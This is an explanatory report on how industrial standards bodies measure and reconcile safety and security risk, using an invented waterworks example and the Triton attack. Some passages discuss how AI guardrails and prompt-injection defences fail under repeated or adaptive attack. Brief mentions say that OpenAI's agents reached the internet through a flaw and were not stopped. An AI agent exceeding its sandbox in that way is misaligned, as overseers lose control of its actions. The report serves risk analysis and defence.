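### Faults that strike at random and faults in the design

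Failure rates suit parts that break at random. Engineers can test a thousand valves, count the failures and expect the next thousand to behave much the same. Khlaaf explains that software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that only a change to the design or something similar can remove. If a bug makes the analyser misread every value above 9.99 mg per litre, the analyser will miss every overdose above that level, however rarely it has failed before.

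If two analysers each fail at random in one emergency in 100, independently of each other, both will fail in one emergency in 10,000. But the second adds no protection against a bug that both contain.

The safety standards therefore treat design faults separately. In *IEC TR 63069*, another message to the safety engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2019) explains that the numerical targets apply to random failures. For design faults, developers have to achieve a "systematic capability" that matches the SIL, and long tables list methods for doing so. So a SIL 2 label on software is mostly a record of how carefully someone developed it.

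This approach works less well for AI. Khlaaf points out that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so a careful development process gives less assurance about the result. Language models also blur the distinction between the two kinds of fault. The waterworks assistant generates text partly at random, so it might misread a unit once in 1,000 tries. If the same question were worded differently, it might fail every time.

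### Grading the attacker

The IEC 62443 security standards also have four levels, which grade the attacker that a system should withstand. *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide from the industry alliance ISAGCA, describes these levels.

| Level | Protects against | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
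| SL 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

The table contains no probabilities. ISA (2016) contrasts the SIL, a band of average failure probability, with the security level (SL), a set of qualitative requirements for designing and operating a system. A valve's SIL 3 rating therefore has little in common with a network's SL 3 rating, even though the numbers match.

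Each part of a plant can have a separate security level for each of seven groups of requirements, such as system integrity, data confidentiality and resource availability. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) describes a German railway guideline that keeps confidentiality at level 1 even where integrity is at level 4, because confidentiality has little effect on train safety.

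The guideline bases the initial level on the resources and knowledge of a realistic attacker. It then lowers the level by one if the attacker would have to be on site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack could do little harm to safety. At the waterworks, an attacker with moderate resources who knew the control system would call for level 3, or level 2 if the attack worked only on site.

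Levels defined by attackers' abilities can go out of date when attackers improve, whereas a valve's failure rate does not depend on what attackers know. If an AI system lets people with generic skills do what used to take a control engineer, a plant built to level 2 may face level 3 attacks even though nothing in the plant has changed.

### The search for a security number

Security levels were supposed to resemble SILs more closely than they do. In May 2009, ISA's security and safety committees, ISA99 and ISA84, planned a joint group. *ISA99 plans Working Group on cyber security and safety* (2009) lists the group's first task as a method for security levels "similar to that of the current Safety Integrity Levels".

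In *Security Assurance Levels* (2010), Dale Peterson imagines a label on each component giving its expected rate of compromise. Such labels would be appealing because an engineer could use them to calculate a rate for the whole plant. But attackers' motivation varies from one target to another, and Peterson adds that there was too little data on threats, vulnerabilities and how often attackers compromise control equipment.

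James Gilsinn, the joint group's technical editor, soon argued against a single number. In *Security Assurance Levels*, Gilsinn and Schierholz (2010) wrote that security is much harder than safety to express as one number because it involves a much broader range of consequences and circumstances. They proposed a set of levels instead. Peterson accepted that this might be necessary but noted that it was further from the simple number plant owners wanted.

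A 2015 draft of IEC 62443-3-2, the part on risk assessment, tried to bring the arithmetic back. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, works through its example. An assessor rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them to get a risk *R*. The required security level is then the whole-number part of

*R/4 − 1/4*, up to a maximum of 4.

The draft divides by 4 because it treats a risk of 4 as tolerable, but it doesn't explain why. The results can be strange. A remote chance (1) of major damage (4) gives a risk of 4 and a security level of 0, which means no protection, while a trivial nuisance (1) that is certain to happen (5) gives a risk of 5 and a level of 1.

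Braband's main objection is that the ratings only rank things. "Major" damage is worse than "minor" damage, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings makes no more sense than multiplying letters. Even when each category stands for a range of real values, two dangers with the same score can differ in risk by a factor of almost 1,000. The draft also turned security levels into a measure of risk reduction, although other parts of the standard define them by type of attacker. Braband calls the approach "pseudo-quantification" and considers it dangerous because users no longer need to think about security itself.

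The draft failed its vote, and the committee had to start again. According to ISAGCA, the version published in 2020 requires a risk assessment but lets the plant's owner choose the method. Another planned part, on quantitative security metrics, had still not come out in June 2025. By then, sixteen years after the joint group started, the industry's four security levels still had no corresponding failure rates.

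### Average loss and worst loss

The two ways of thinking about risk correspond to two mathematical problems. Let *d* be a design, *x* a situation it may face and *L(d, x)* the loss that results. A safety engineer looks for the design that minimises the average loss when situations follow a fixed probability distribution *D*:

min over *d* of E[*L(d, x)*], with *x* drawn from *D*

A security engineer looks for the design that minimises the worst loss an adversary can cause by choosing from a set of possible attacks *A*:

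min over *d* of max over *x* in *A* of *L(d, x)*

Suppose the waterworks has two chlorine sensors on its network and can afford one more protection. It could buy software that compares the sensors and reacts instantly when their readings differ, or a slower, separately wired cut-off. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Event | Chance per year without an attack | People ill with the software | People ill with the cut-off |
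|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor sticks | 10% | 0 | 20 |
| Both sensors give the same false reading | 0.01% | 5,000 | 20 |
| Average per year | | 0.5 | 2 |
| Worst case | | 5,000 | 20 |

The software is four times better on average, and the cut-off is 250 times better in the worst case. An intruder who can forge both readings will choose the second event, so its low natural probability does not protect the town. Qi and colleagues make the same point about AI. If a failure happens by accident once in a million times, an attacker who controls the route to it may be able to cause it every time.

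Worst-case planning also has a weakness, since the answer depends on which attacks are in *A*. An attacker who can do anything can defeat both designs, and the calculation then gives no reason to prefer either. Engineers therefore have to decide which attackers to defend against, and the four security levels are a rough way of doing so.

Game theory can combine chance with an opponent's choice. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)* (2017) describes a method in which experts consider each pairing of a defence with an attack, such as a code injection while staff are reinstalling a machine, and estimate how likely different amounts of damage are. The defender then looks for the strategy most likely to leave the attacker stuck far from anything valuable.

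### One failure in a thousand

Suppose that a chatbot's guardrail fails once in 1,000 tries and that each try is independent of the others. If *p* is the chance of failure on one try, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Tries | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding, and a simple program can send 1,000 requests in an afternoon. The provider can reduce *n* as well as *p*. If it closes an account after 50 refusals, the user's chance falls to about 5%, but a user with 20 accounts has a 63% chance again.

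Real failures are seldom independent. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a version of the chatbot has a flaw that lets 1% of tries through, and that without the flaw nothing gets through. The average failure rate is still one in 1,000, but someone who tries 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of succeeding, compared with about 63% if failures were independent. If 1,000 people each try 1,000 times, independent failures would let about 632 of them succeed, whereas the possible shared flaw creates a 10% chance that nearly all of them succeed and a 90% chance that none do.

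Walkington and Sugavanam (2019) note in *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security* that one attack can hit many systems at once, and suggest that a plant's security level may therefore need to be higher than its safety integrity level (SIL). Shared flaws also undermine layers of protection. Two filters that each miss one harmful request in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent, but the second adds no protection if both miss the same requests.

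Attackers also learn. If an attacker starts with a one in 1,000 chance of success per try and that chance doubles after every 100 tries, the probability of at least one success in 400 tries is 78%, compared with 33% for an attacker who learns nothing. Once a method works reliably, the attacker can publish it, and the next person may need only one try, so the original failure rate is then almost useless for predicting whether an attack will succeed.

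### What an average shows and what a jailbreak shows

AI developers often report an average harmful-response rate, the share of test prompts that get a harmful answer. This rate helps predict what ordinary users will encounter if they ask roughly what the testers asked. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 independent tries can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000 for prompts of that kind. The result doesn't cover new prompts that someone later writes to get around the guardrail.

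One successful jailbreak proves that a model's safeguards can be bypassed, but it doesn't show how many people would find the method, how much work it takes, or whether the model's answer would help anyone do harm.

Attempts in 2025 to extract books from commercial models show how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. A tester who asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 only once would have recorded both as safe, since both refused at first. A tester who checked only whether a jailbreak exists would also have rated them equally, although GPT-4.1 took 20 times as many tries.

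In the public prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported in 2026, all 13 models failed at least once, but at very different rates. Attacks succeeded on 0.5% of attempts against the best model and 8.5% against the worst. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 139 for an even chance of success against the best model and eight against the worst. That is only a rough guide, because contestants differed in skill and could learn from their failures. The difference would still matter to a company choosing a model, even though all 13 would fail a strict security test.

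Google DeepMind's 2025 tests of Gemini combined a worst case with an average. The researchers' best attack had an average success rate of over 70% across many conversations. A single test of this kind is much more informative about a determined attacker than an average over ordinary emails would be, but it covers only the attacks the researchers thought of.

Security researchers have good reason to distrust averages. If a model fails on 10 of 1,000 dangerous requests, its failure rate is 1%. A developer who adds 9,000 harmless questions to the test can report 0.1% without changing the model. Qi and colleagues explain that in security research a single successful attack largely discredits a defence, because attackers will use whatever works.

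Safety researchers can answer that this standard rejects useful protection. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work on image recognition in which a defence that attackers had beaten still made the system considerably more robust to common distortions. Likewise, a guardrail that a skilled attacker can bypass may still stop a teenager from getting dangerous instructions by accident. Removing it because of one jailbreak would make the product less safe for most people.

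### Can anyone quantify security risk?

Braband gives the best argument that nobody can assign a rate to attacks. Safety engineers rely on past statistics, but the danger from attackers can change as soon as someone discovers a new vulnerability. Targeted attacks do not happen at random, and they exploit design faults, for which rates mean little. An assessor can still offer a personal estimate, but a safety authority would find it hard to approve a railway on that basis when lives are at stake. Walkington and Sugavanam similarly write that historical data is largely unavailable and may be of limited use for forecasting.

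Other researchers have put numbers on attacks all the same. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026) applies the mathematics of equipment reliability to a Siemens control system design for water treatment plants. Each step of an attack gets a probability from EPSS, a public scoring system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a known vulnerability. An attack along one path succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. The target is safe only if every path fails:

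*P(target) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pⱼ)*

The estimated probability of exploitation was close to one for several network devices, substantial for some of the controllers, and low or negligible for other machines. These estimates would show an engineer with a small budget where to start, which a security level does not.

The exact probabilities are less reliable. The formula treats the paths as independent, but attackers often have to get through the same firewall first. If that step has a 50% chance of success and each of two onward routes has an 80% chance, the true probability of reaching the target is 48%, but the formula gives 64%. EPSS also covers only known vulnerabilities, so it would have missed the flaw through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet.

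Similar assumptions are common. The model in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) lets an attacker try each step only once, although the paper mentions more flexible versions. If the attacker can make five independent tries, a step with a 20% chance of success per try has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. In *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* (2026), the likelihood of some attacks depends on how often a particular input occurs in normal use, with 1% as an example. That estimate is reasonable if the attacker has to wait for the input, but far too low if the attacker can send it.

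Engineers can therefore measure much about security, including how many tries an attack takes, what it costs and how much damage would follow. The hardest thing to estimate is whether a capable person will decide to attack, but choosing between protections may not require a precise estimate. In the waterworks example, the separately wired cut-off is the better choice on average if the yearly chance of someone forging both sensor readings exceeds about one in 3,300. Nobody can say whether the true chance is 1% or 5%, but either figure would justify buying the cut-off.

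## How industrial standards bodies tried to join safety and security

*ISA99 plans Working Group on cyber security and safety* reports that the joint group ISA's safety and security committees planned in May 2009 was to develop ways of identifying the deliberate threats and systematic faults that could expose hazards in a plant, as well as searching for a security number. William Johnson, who chaired the safety committee (ISA84), said its standards listed cyber security as a potential threat but dealt mostly with hardware faults and device reliability.

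Since then, ISA and the IEC have published several documents on how the two professions should work together, but few of them impose any requirements on plants.

### Requirements and advice

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company must meet the requirements to claim that it meets the standard, but it can ignore the recommendations. The requirements bind only companies that make this claim or have to meet the standard under a law or contract. The IEC describes all its publications as recommendations for international use.

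| Document | Year | Kind | What it asks for | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | 2010 | Requirements | Consider malicious acts when looking for hazards | Current |
| ISA-TR84.00.09 | 2013, 2017, 2024 | Advice | Security work in every phase of the safety life cycle | Part 1 of the 2024 edition is out |
| IEC 61511, second edition | 2016 | Requirements | A security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system | Current |
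| IEC TR 63069 | 2019 | Advice | Separate safety and security work, with exchanges between them | Current |
| IEC PAS 63325 | 2020 | Provisional requirements and advice | Coordination of the two life cycles | Withdrawn |
| IEC TS 63069 | – | Planned requirements and advice | Use of IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 on the same system | In drafting |
| IEC 61508, third edition | – | Requirements | Security requirements in the hazard and risk analysis only | Final vote closed for Parts 1 and 2 |

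The clearest obligation is in IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in refineries, chemical plants and similar industries. Its 2016 edition says that "a security risk assessment shall be carried out" to find the vulnerabilities of these systems, according to ISAGCA's *Cyber-Related Process Hazard Analysis* (2020). ISAGCA adds that much other programmable safety equipment, such as fire-water pumps, sprinklers and ventilation for hazardous areas, is open to attack. The series IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains the 2016 edition, with an amendment from 2017.

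PAS 63325 was temporary by design. A publicly available specification (PAS) needs approval from only a simple majority of the voting committee members, and it lasts two years, with one possible extension of up to two more. The IEC must then turn it into another type of document or withdraw it. The IEC published PAS 63325, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS*, in December 2020 and withdrew it in January 2025, just after the four years had run out. So the withdrawal probably doesn't mean that the committee rejected its contents.

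The IEC is combining the PAS with its 2019 technical report into a new technical specification, TS 63069, according to *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, a PERA training module by the engineer Ian Gibson. Gibson calls the draft "purely informative", but he wrote that before ISA's 2024 edition appeared. *Framework for safety and security*, a page from the German standards institute DIN on a project begun in April 2025, says the specification will contain both requirements and recommendations. If the final text keeps the requirements, plants will again have requirements for joining safety and security. Meanwhile, the technical report remains in force, and IEC's European counterpart confirmed its own version in February 2026.

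### The third edition of IEC 61508

The IEC had not published the third edition when voting on Parts 1 and 2 closed on November 13, 2026, and it still listed Part 1 as in development afterwards. Part 3, on software, had reached the final-draft stage on June 1. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition in early 2027. Its timetable is not very reliable, since it lists a committee draft for early 2026 that the IEC had circulated in February 2025, but early 2027 seems plausible now that the vote is over.

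The new edition of IEC 61508 limits its security requirements to the hazard and risk analysis, where engineers must consider malicious and unauthorised actions during every relevant phase of the equipment's life. It refers them to IEC 62443 and other security standards for protective measures. At the waterworks, the safety engineer would have to consider whether someone could tamper with the analyser that closes the outlet, but IEC 61508 would not require a password or a firewall.

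In a stronger sentence in the 2025 draft of Part 1, the IEC wrote that it was "essential that measures be taken" in all relevant phases if a security assessment found a reasonably foreseeable risk. The IEC's summary of the final version repeats the limit but omits that sentence.

The limit is defensible because IEC 62443 already covers protective measures, and two standards with separate rules for the same firewall would soon contradict each other. The drawback is that a plant can follow its safety standard fully, find a serious threat, and still depend on a second standard to deal with it.

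### Three ways to divide the work

IEC TR 63069 recommends that safety and security engineers work separately and exchange results. At the waterworks, the safety engineer would identify the equipment that prevents an overdose, and the security engineer would protect it and report any security measure that might interfere with it. A higher-level risk assessment would then use both engineers' results. Each engineer would keep familiar methods, and the plant would need little reorganisation. The safety engineer would also rely on the "security environment", the assumption that the security measures work. Critics dispute this assumption.

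Exchanging results helps only if the recipient has to judge what they mean. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the June 2026 security alert to an approved test, but nobody stopped the agents.

The engineers could instead follow one combined life cycle, from the first plans for the plant to its dismantling. ISA's *Cybersecurity Related to the Functional Safety Lifecycle* (2017) describes a single management process in which different specialists remain responsible for their own parts. Its main argument is that an intruder on a shared network could start an emergency and also disable the layers of protection meant to stop it, so nobody can know how independent those layers are without security work in every phase. ISA also hopes that the "Us versus Them" culture between the professions can become "We".

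The 2024 edition keeps this approach. Bassett (2025), in *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle*, recommends security assessments alongside the safety assessments at five points:

- after the risk assessment
- after detailed design
- after installation but before start-up
- after some experience of operation
- after modifications and before dismantling

Safety and security work are hard to combine because they follow different schedules. ISA says that plants should revisit a hazard analysis at least every five years, but reassess security after each change to software or hardware. Gibson similarly says that engineers can validate a safety design and freeze it, whereas security may deteriorate unless someone keeps installing patches. A safety design that includes an AI system is harder to freeze. If the vendor replaces the model behind the waterworks assistant,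 the new one may misread units that the old one read correctly, so the plant would need to repeat some of its safety tests.

The third arrangement, used in IEC 61508, puts security questions inside the hazard analysis. The team then treats an attack as one more possible cause of an overdose, and discusses it with the people who know what an overdose does. This is less work for a plant than a combined life cycle, but the team is likely to leave out leaks that cannot physically hurt anyone.

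### From hazards to a joint specification

Annex D of the draft TS 63069 details a combined sequence. The steps below follow PERA's account of it, with the waterworks added as an example. A zone is a group of equipment that the security team protects together, and a conduit is a connection between zones.

| Step | What the team does | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the system | Lists the equipment and who is responsible for it | The list includes pumps, controllers, analysers and the AI assistant |
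| 2. Analyse the hazards | Identifies dangerous events and the functions that could prevent them | Too much chlorine could reach the town |
| 3. Allocate safety functions | Assigns each function to a layer of protection and marks the equipment on the network diagram | A separate analyser will close the outlet |
| 4. Make a first security assessment | Takes the worst consequences from the safety work and rates each group of equipment as if it had no protection | Anyone who controls the dosing could poison the town |
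| 5. Divide the network | Draws zones and conduits | The analyser and the assistant go into different zones |
| 6. Write initial safety requirements | Records what the safety equipment must do and what data it needs | The analyser must also report its readings to the operators |
| 7. Make a detailed security assessment, if the first rating was too high | Studies particular attacks and the risk left after existing protection | A hijacked assistant might send the analyser a command |
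| 8. Consolidate the requirements | Combines the safety and security requirements | The analyser can send readings out but accepts no commands from the network |

If the remaining risk is too high, the team revises its work and assesses it again. Sometimes no solution fits the plant's existing policies, and the team has to reconsider what it set out to build. The waterworks might decide that the assistant should recommend doses and leave the operators to set them.

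The most useful exchange happens between steps 3 and 4, when the security engineer learns which equipment could hurt people before thinking about who might attack it, and can concentrate on protecting that equipment. In step 8, the engineers record the safety requirement for readings and the security requirement to isolate the analyser in the same document. If they had written separate specifications, an installer might have been the first to notice that the two requirements conflict.

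Confidentiality has a minor role. In comparing the two disciplines, ISA says that a loss of integrity or availability affects functional safety directly, while a loss of confidentiality affects it only indirectly. A stolen network diagram would therefore probably get a low rating in step 4, even though it could help an intruder plan a later attack. Data protection requirements can still be added in step 8, because the final list includes requirements from company policy and regulations as well as from the risk assessments.

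Gibson places the sequence late in preliminary engineering, before the owners fix the budget and schedule. For an AI agent, the equivalent time would be before anyone decides which tools and accounts it gets. After that, removing its access to the pumps means taking away a feature that people already use.

### Cyber process hazard analysis

In a process hazard analysis, a team goes through a plant piece by piece and asks what could go wrong. In a common version, called HAZOP, the team considers deviations such as "more flow" or "no flow" at each point. These studies traditionally left out sabotage. ISAGCA writes that the debate about including it intensified after malware aimed at process safety systems appeared in 2017.

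A cyber process hazard analysis starts from the finished safety study. The team picks out the worst consequences for health, safety, security and the environment. It then looks for scenarios in which the initiating event and every barrier are "hackable". For each scenario, it tries to add at least one barrier that nobody can hack, such as a mechanical relief valve. If that is impossible, the team treats an attack as more likely to succeed and specifies strong security measures for the existing barriers.

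Three scenarios from the imaginary waterworks show how the selection works.

| Scenario | Is the initiating event hackable? | Is every barrier hackable? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller runs the chlorine pump too fast | Yes | Yes: a limit in the software, an alarm on the operator's screen and an analyser on the network | Yes |
| The controller runs the pump too slowly | Yes | No: a worker also tests the water by hand each morning | No |
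| A worker drops a chlorine cylinder | No | Yes: the gas alarm is on the network | No |

Invented figures show why the overdose needs attention. Suppose the controller runs the pump too fast once in ten years, the software limit fails one time in 10, the operator misses the alarm one time in 10, and the analyser fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the frequency of an overdose reaching the town is

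*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year*,

or once in 100,000 years. An intruder who gets control of the network can speed up the pump and disable all three barriers. Even if that happens only once in 1,000 years, it makes an overdose about 100 times as likely as the safety study suggested.

The waterworks could replace the networked analyser with one that has no software and is wired directly to the outlet valve. If the new analyser also fails one time in 100, successful intrusions would cause an overdose once in 100,000 years. Intrusions and accidents together would then cause an overdose about once every 50,000 years.

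The team can find this problem without the invented attack rate, because it only has to answer yes or no for each barrier. This helps considerably when nobody knows how often attackers will try. But a weak barrier can also pass a yes-or-no check. For example, the worker's morning test keeps the underdose off the list, even though badly treated water could flow into the town for most of a day before anyone noticed.

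The answers also require detailed knowledge of the equipment. ISAGCA's article, which draws on the oil company Shell's experience, warns that changing a sensor's range can disable a safety function. Suppose the analyser reports chlorine as a percentage of its range, and the safety controller assumes a range of 0 to 10 mg per litre. If an intruder changes the analyser's range to 0 to 100, a dangerous 20 mg per litre is reported as 20%, which the controller interprets as a normal 2 mg per litre. A team that checked only the controller's password would miss this weakness.

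Starting from the safety study can also leave gaps in the security assessment. Bassett points out that an attacker can cause several hazards at once, with consequences that a traditional study may not have identified. The study may have no scenario for the most likely attacks. ISAGCA writes that most security scenarios lead only to lost business and a damaged reputation, while safety studies typically leave out lost business. ISAGCA therefore wants the security assessment to cover lost business, for example by estimating how long production would stop if ransomware locked every computer in the plant.

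The method transfers fairly well to an AI agent with a defined job. For each barrier, the team can ask whether the agent could change it or mislead the person who operates it. If the waterworks assistant decides which alarms to show, the operator is no longer an independent barrier against its mistakes. The method is much less useful for a chatbot sold to the public, because nobody has a complete list of the ways its customers could hurt people. Many of the barriers, such as controls on the sale of poisons, are also someone else's responsibility.

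### What the standards say about AI in plants

The joint committee of the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) starts from physical harm. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety with the number TR 5469, covers three ways in which AI and safety equipment can meet:

- AI works inside a safety function. At the waterworks, a model might judge from several sensors whether to close the outlet.
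- A safety function without AI protects people from equipment that AI controls. The wired analyser would do this for the assistant.
- Engineers use AI to design a safety function, for example by asking a model to write the analyser's shutdown logic.

ISO/IEC warns that the behaviour of machine-learning systems is hard to explain and their performance hard to guarantee. The report lists six risk factors, including malicious inputs, the level of automation and changes in the environment. It offers only advice, but a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is to follow. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says that Part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses. According to the British standards body BSI, the series will also discuss in general terms how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed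 the comment period in April 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will rely on this work. In the 2025 draft, IEC sorts AI software into three technology classes. Roughly, engineers can assess class I with existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate methods yet. The draft applies to class I on its own and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. It has no route for class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a safety integrity level. A large language model would probably fall into class III, so a waterworks could hardly claim to meet the standard if it used one as its safety function. The model could still recommend or set doses if a conventional safety function protected against unsafe ones.

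Government guidance is more mixed. In their 2025 principles for AI in plants, CISA and its partners define safety as physical safety and define security in terms of the CIA triad. Their table of risks starts with problems in the AI system, such as manipulated models, poor data and "drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as the plant changes. It then lists each problem's effects on the plant, which often include a risk to functional safety. A hazard analysis would start with the harm, such as poisoned water, and work back to its possible causes.

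The guidance's worked example, an AI system that predicts when an industrial generator will fail, shows the difference. The stated risk is that staff might replace equipment too early. The safety and security requirements are to protect the data, limit the load on the network and keep false alarms rare. The example also requires reliable detection of failures, but it doesn't cover what would happen if the AI missed one and the generator broke down without warning, which is probably where a safety engineer would begin.

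Other parts of the advice are closer to safety engineering. CISA and its partners want plants to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and to add the new ways an AI system can fail to their existing safety procedures. They also want vendors to tell customers about signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to reporting ordinary security vulnerabilities. They recommend sending data out of the plant to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in, which reduces the chance of an intrusion and also keeps a faulty model away from the plant's equipment.

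All of this is voluntary. CISA and its partners note that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. They single out three technical standards from the European standards body ETSI, two on cyber security for AI models and systems and one on the security of the data supply chain. A plant owner who followed only those three would learn much about protecting the assistant and its data, but would still need a hazard analysis to decide how much chlorine the assistant may add.

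## Can safety be judged on the assumption that security holds?

A safety engineer who leaves security to a colleague still has to assume something about it. The first guiding principle of IEC TR 63069, which Ladkin quotes in full, is that countermeasures should protect safety functions from threats and that engineers should evaluate those functions "based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures". At the waterworks, the safety engineer would calculate how often the chlorine analyser fails to close the outlet, leaving out the chance that an intruder has switched it off.

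Ladkin accepts the first part and thinks there is "a lot wrong" with the second.

### What the security environment is for

The assumption applies inside a "security environment", which the IEC defines as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". A longer passage that Ladkin quotes describes it as all the countermeasures around the edge, between pieces of equipment inside, and on the equipment itself. For the analyser, these might be a firewall, a rule blocking commands from the AI assistant, and a password for changing its settings.

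With this arrangement, neither profession has to master the other's methods. Security engineers don't need to calculate probabilities of failure on demand, and safety engineers don't need to keep up with newly discovered software flaws.

Assuming that security holds also spares the safety engineer from estimating the likelihood of a successful attack, which nobody knows. Hunter (2019), a member of the group that drafted the report, gives his own views in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*. He points out that when engineers cannot establish how likely a component is to fail, safety analysis suggests treating failure as certain and relying on something else. If engineers applied that rule strictly to attacks, they could give no credit to any safety device that an intruder might reach.

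Some specifications already divide the work this way. The safety specification from the OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes communication standards for machines, calls for a suitable security environment and a threat analysis of the finished installation. Its compliance tests exclude security, on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms are secure enough. A product can pass without the tester checking its security, so the plant's owner has to make sure that someone else checks it.

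### Where the argument can fail

Ladkin reduces the method to four steps. Engineers assess the threats and choose countermeasures, treat those countermeasures as the security environment, analyse safety as if security were assured, and then carry on with the design. The safety analysis is true of the real plant only if three premises hold:

1. The threat assessment missed nothing that could affect safety.
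2. The countermeasures work, and go on working.
3. The countermeasures do not themselves interfere with safety.

On the first premise, Ladkin objects that the method never requires a check that the threat assessment is complete. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, argue that nobody could prove it complete anyway. A fault tree, which shows how component failures lead to an accident, starts from a known design. An attack tree shows the routes an attacker could take, but only those that the people who drew it thought of. The attacker may also add something to the design, such as a wireless device plugged into a spare socket. Safety analysis normally assumes that a system's users are honest and mean well.

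A defender could reply that lists of hazards are incomplete too. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), written by a panel of British specialists that included StJohn-Green, acknowledges this but says a complete list of threats is especially unlikely because vulnerabilities and attackers keep changing. Unlike a mechanical fault such as a worn valve, an attacker will also search for whatever the list left out.

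The second premise requires more than a good list. The British software engineer Martyn Thomas reads the definition as describing a place with no vulnerabilities that could affect safety, and compares it to defining a "magic money tree". He writes that everyone would like such a place, but the definition doesn't help anyone build one or prove that they have one.

Ladkin (2018), in *"Protected" Environments*, shows how the assumption can affect a design. A control computer is in one building and the turbines it controls are in another, connected by cables and a signal repeater. Engineers who assume the whole route is secure will add a checksum to catch errors from electrical noise but see no need for encryption. An employee with access to the repeater can then change the messages. Ladkin asked whether anyone knew of a civilian safety system with an impenetrable security environment, since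 standards are supposed to reflect what engineers can already do.

Ladkin uses the word "impenetrable", though, where the IEC uses "effective". Hunter concedes that the drafters could have phrased the sentence better. As he understands the intention, security specialists should first satisfy themselves that they have minimised the risk to the safety system, and safety engineers can then proceed on that basis. He adds that fully integrating the two kinds of risk management isn't practical, and that the binding requirements are in IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 anyway. He also agrees with David Mentré, another contributor to the discussion, that if an attacker can overwrite the software that controls railway signals and points, no safety function in that software can be trusted, so its designers have to assume some effective security.

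This is a good reply to the charge that the assumption is absurd. It leaves a different problem, because a minimised risk is still a risk, and the safety calculation omits it. The full calculation would be

*P(harm) = P(harm | secure) × P(secure) + P(harm | breached) × P(breached)*

where the vertical bar means "given that the plant is". The safety engineer supplies only *P(harm | secure)*. Suppose that for the waterworks this is one overdose in 5,000 years, that intruders defeat the security with a probability of 1% a year, and that a fifth of those breaches lead to an overdose. Then

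*P(harm) = 0.0002 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0022 per year*,

or about one overdose in 455 years, which is 11 times the risk the owners agreed to. For breaches to do no more than double the agreed risk, the security could fail only about once in 1,000 years. Hunter himself writes that nobody can assure security to the same level of certainty as the safety functions it protects.

The third premise concerns countermeasures that cause danger, such as a security update that blocks a safety function. Before the report was published, Ladkin thought its drafters had ignored this, and asked where any standard required engineers to compare safety and security requirements and resolve contradictions. The published report does somewhat better than he expected. IEC lists a clause on trade-off analysis in the report's contents, and Hunter explains that the third guiding principle is mainly about this danger.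 But all of this is advice, and Ladkin wanted a requirement.

The dispute over IEC TR 63069 continued after its publication. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, called the notion of a security environment "overly-strong", and Thomas (2020), in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, called the report a "misleading guide". The BSI panel lists the report among its useful references but warns against assuming a perfect security boundary. The panel also rejects the idea that a safety system can stay unchanged for years behind a security shield that adapts to each new threat.

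### The Triton attack

In 2017 intruders put malicious software, known as Triton or Trisis, on the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This system was meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) that an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute and others designed the software to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. No court had tried the charges when the department published them.

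The plant shut down safely instead. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders used the software in June and again in August. Bugs in it caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The Justice Department counts two emergency shutdowns. No injuries were reported, but the owner lost production and money.

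Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) write in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, a report for the American research organisation MITRE, that the specialists supporting the safety system at first failed to diagnose a security problem. The owner called in security experts only after repeated failures, and they found the intruders.

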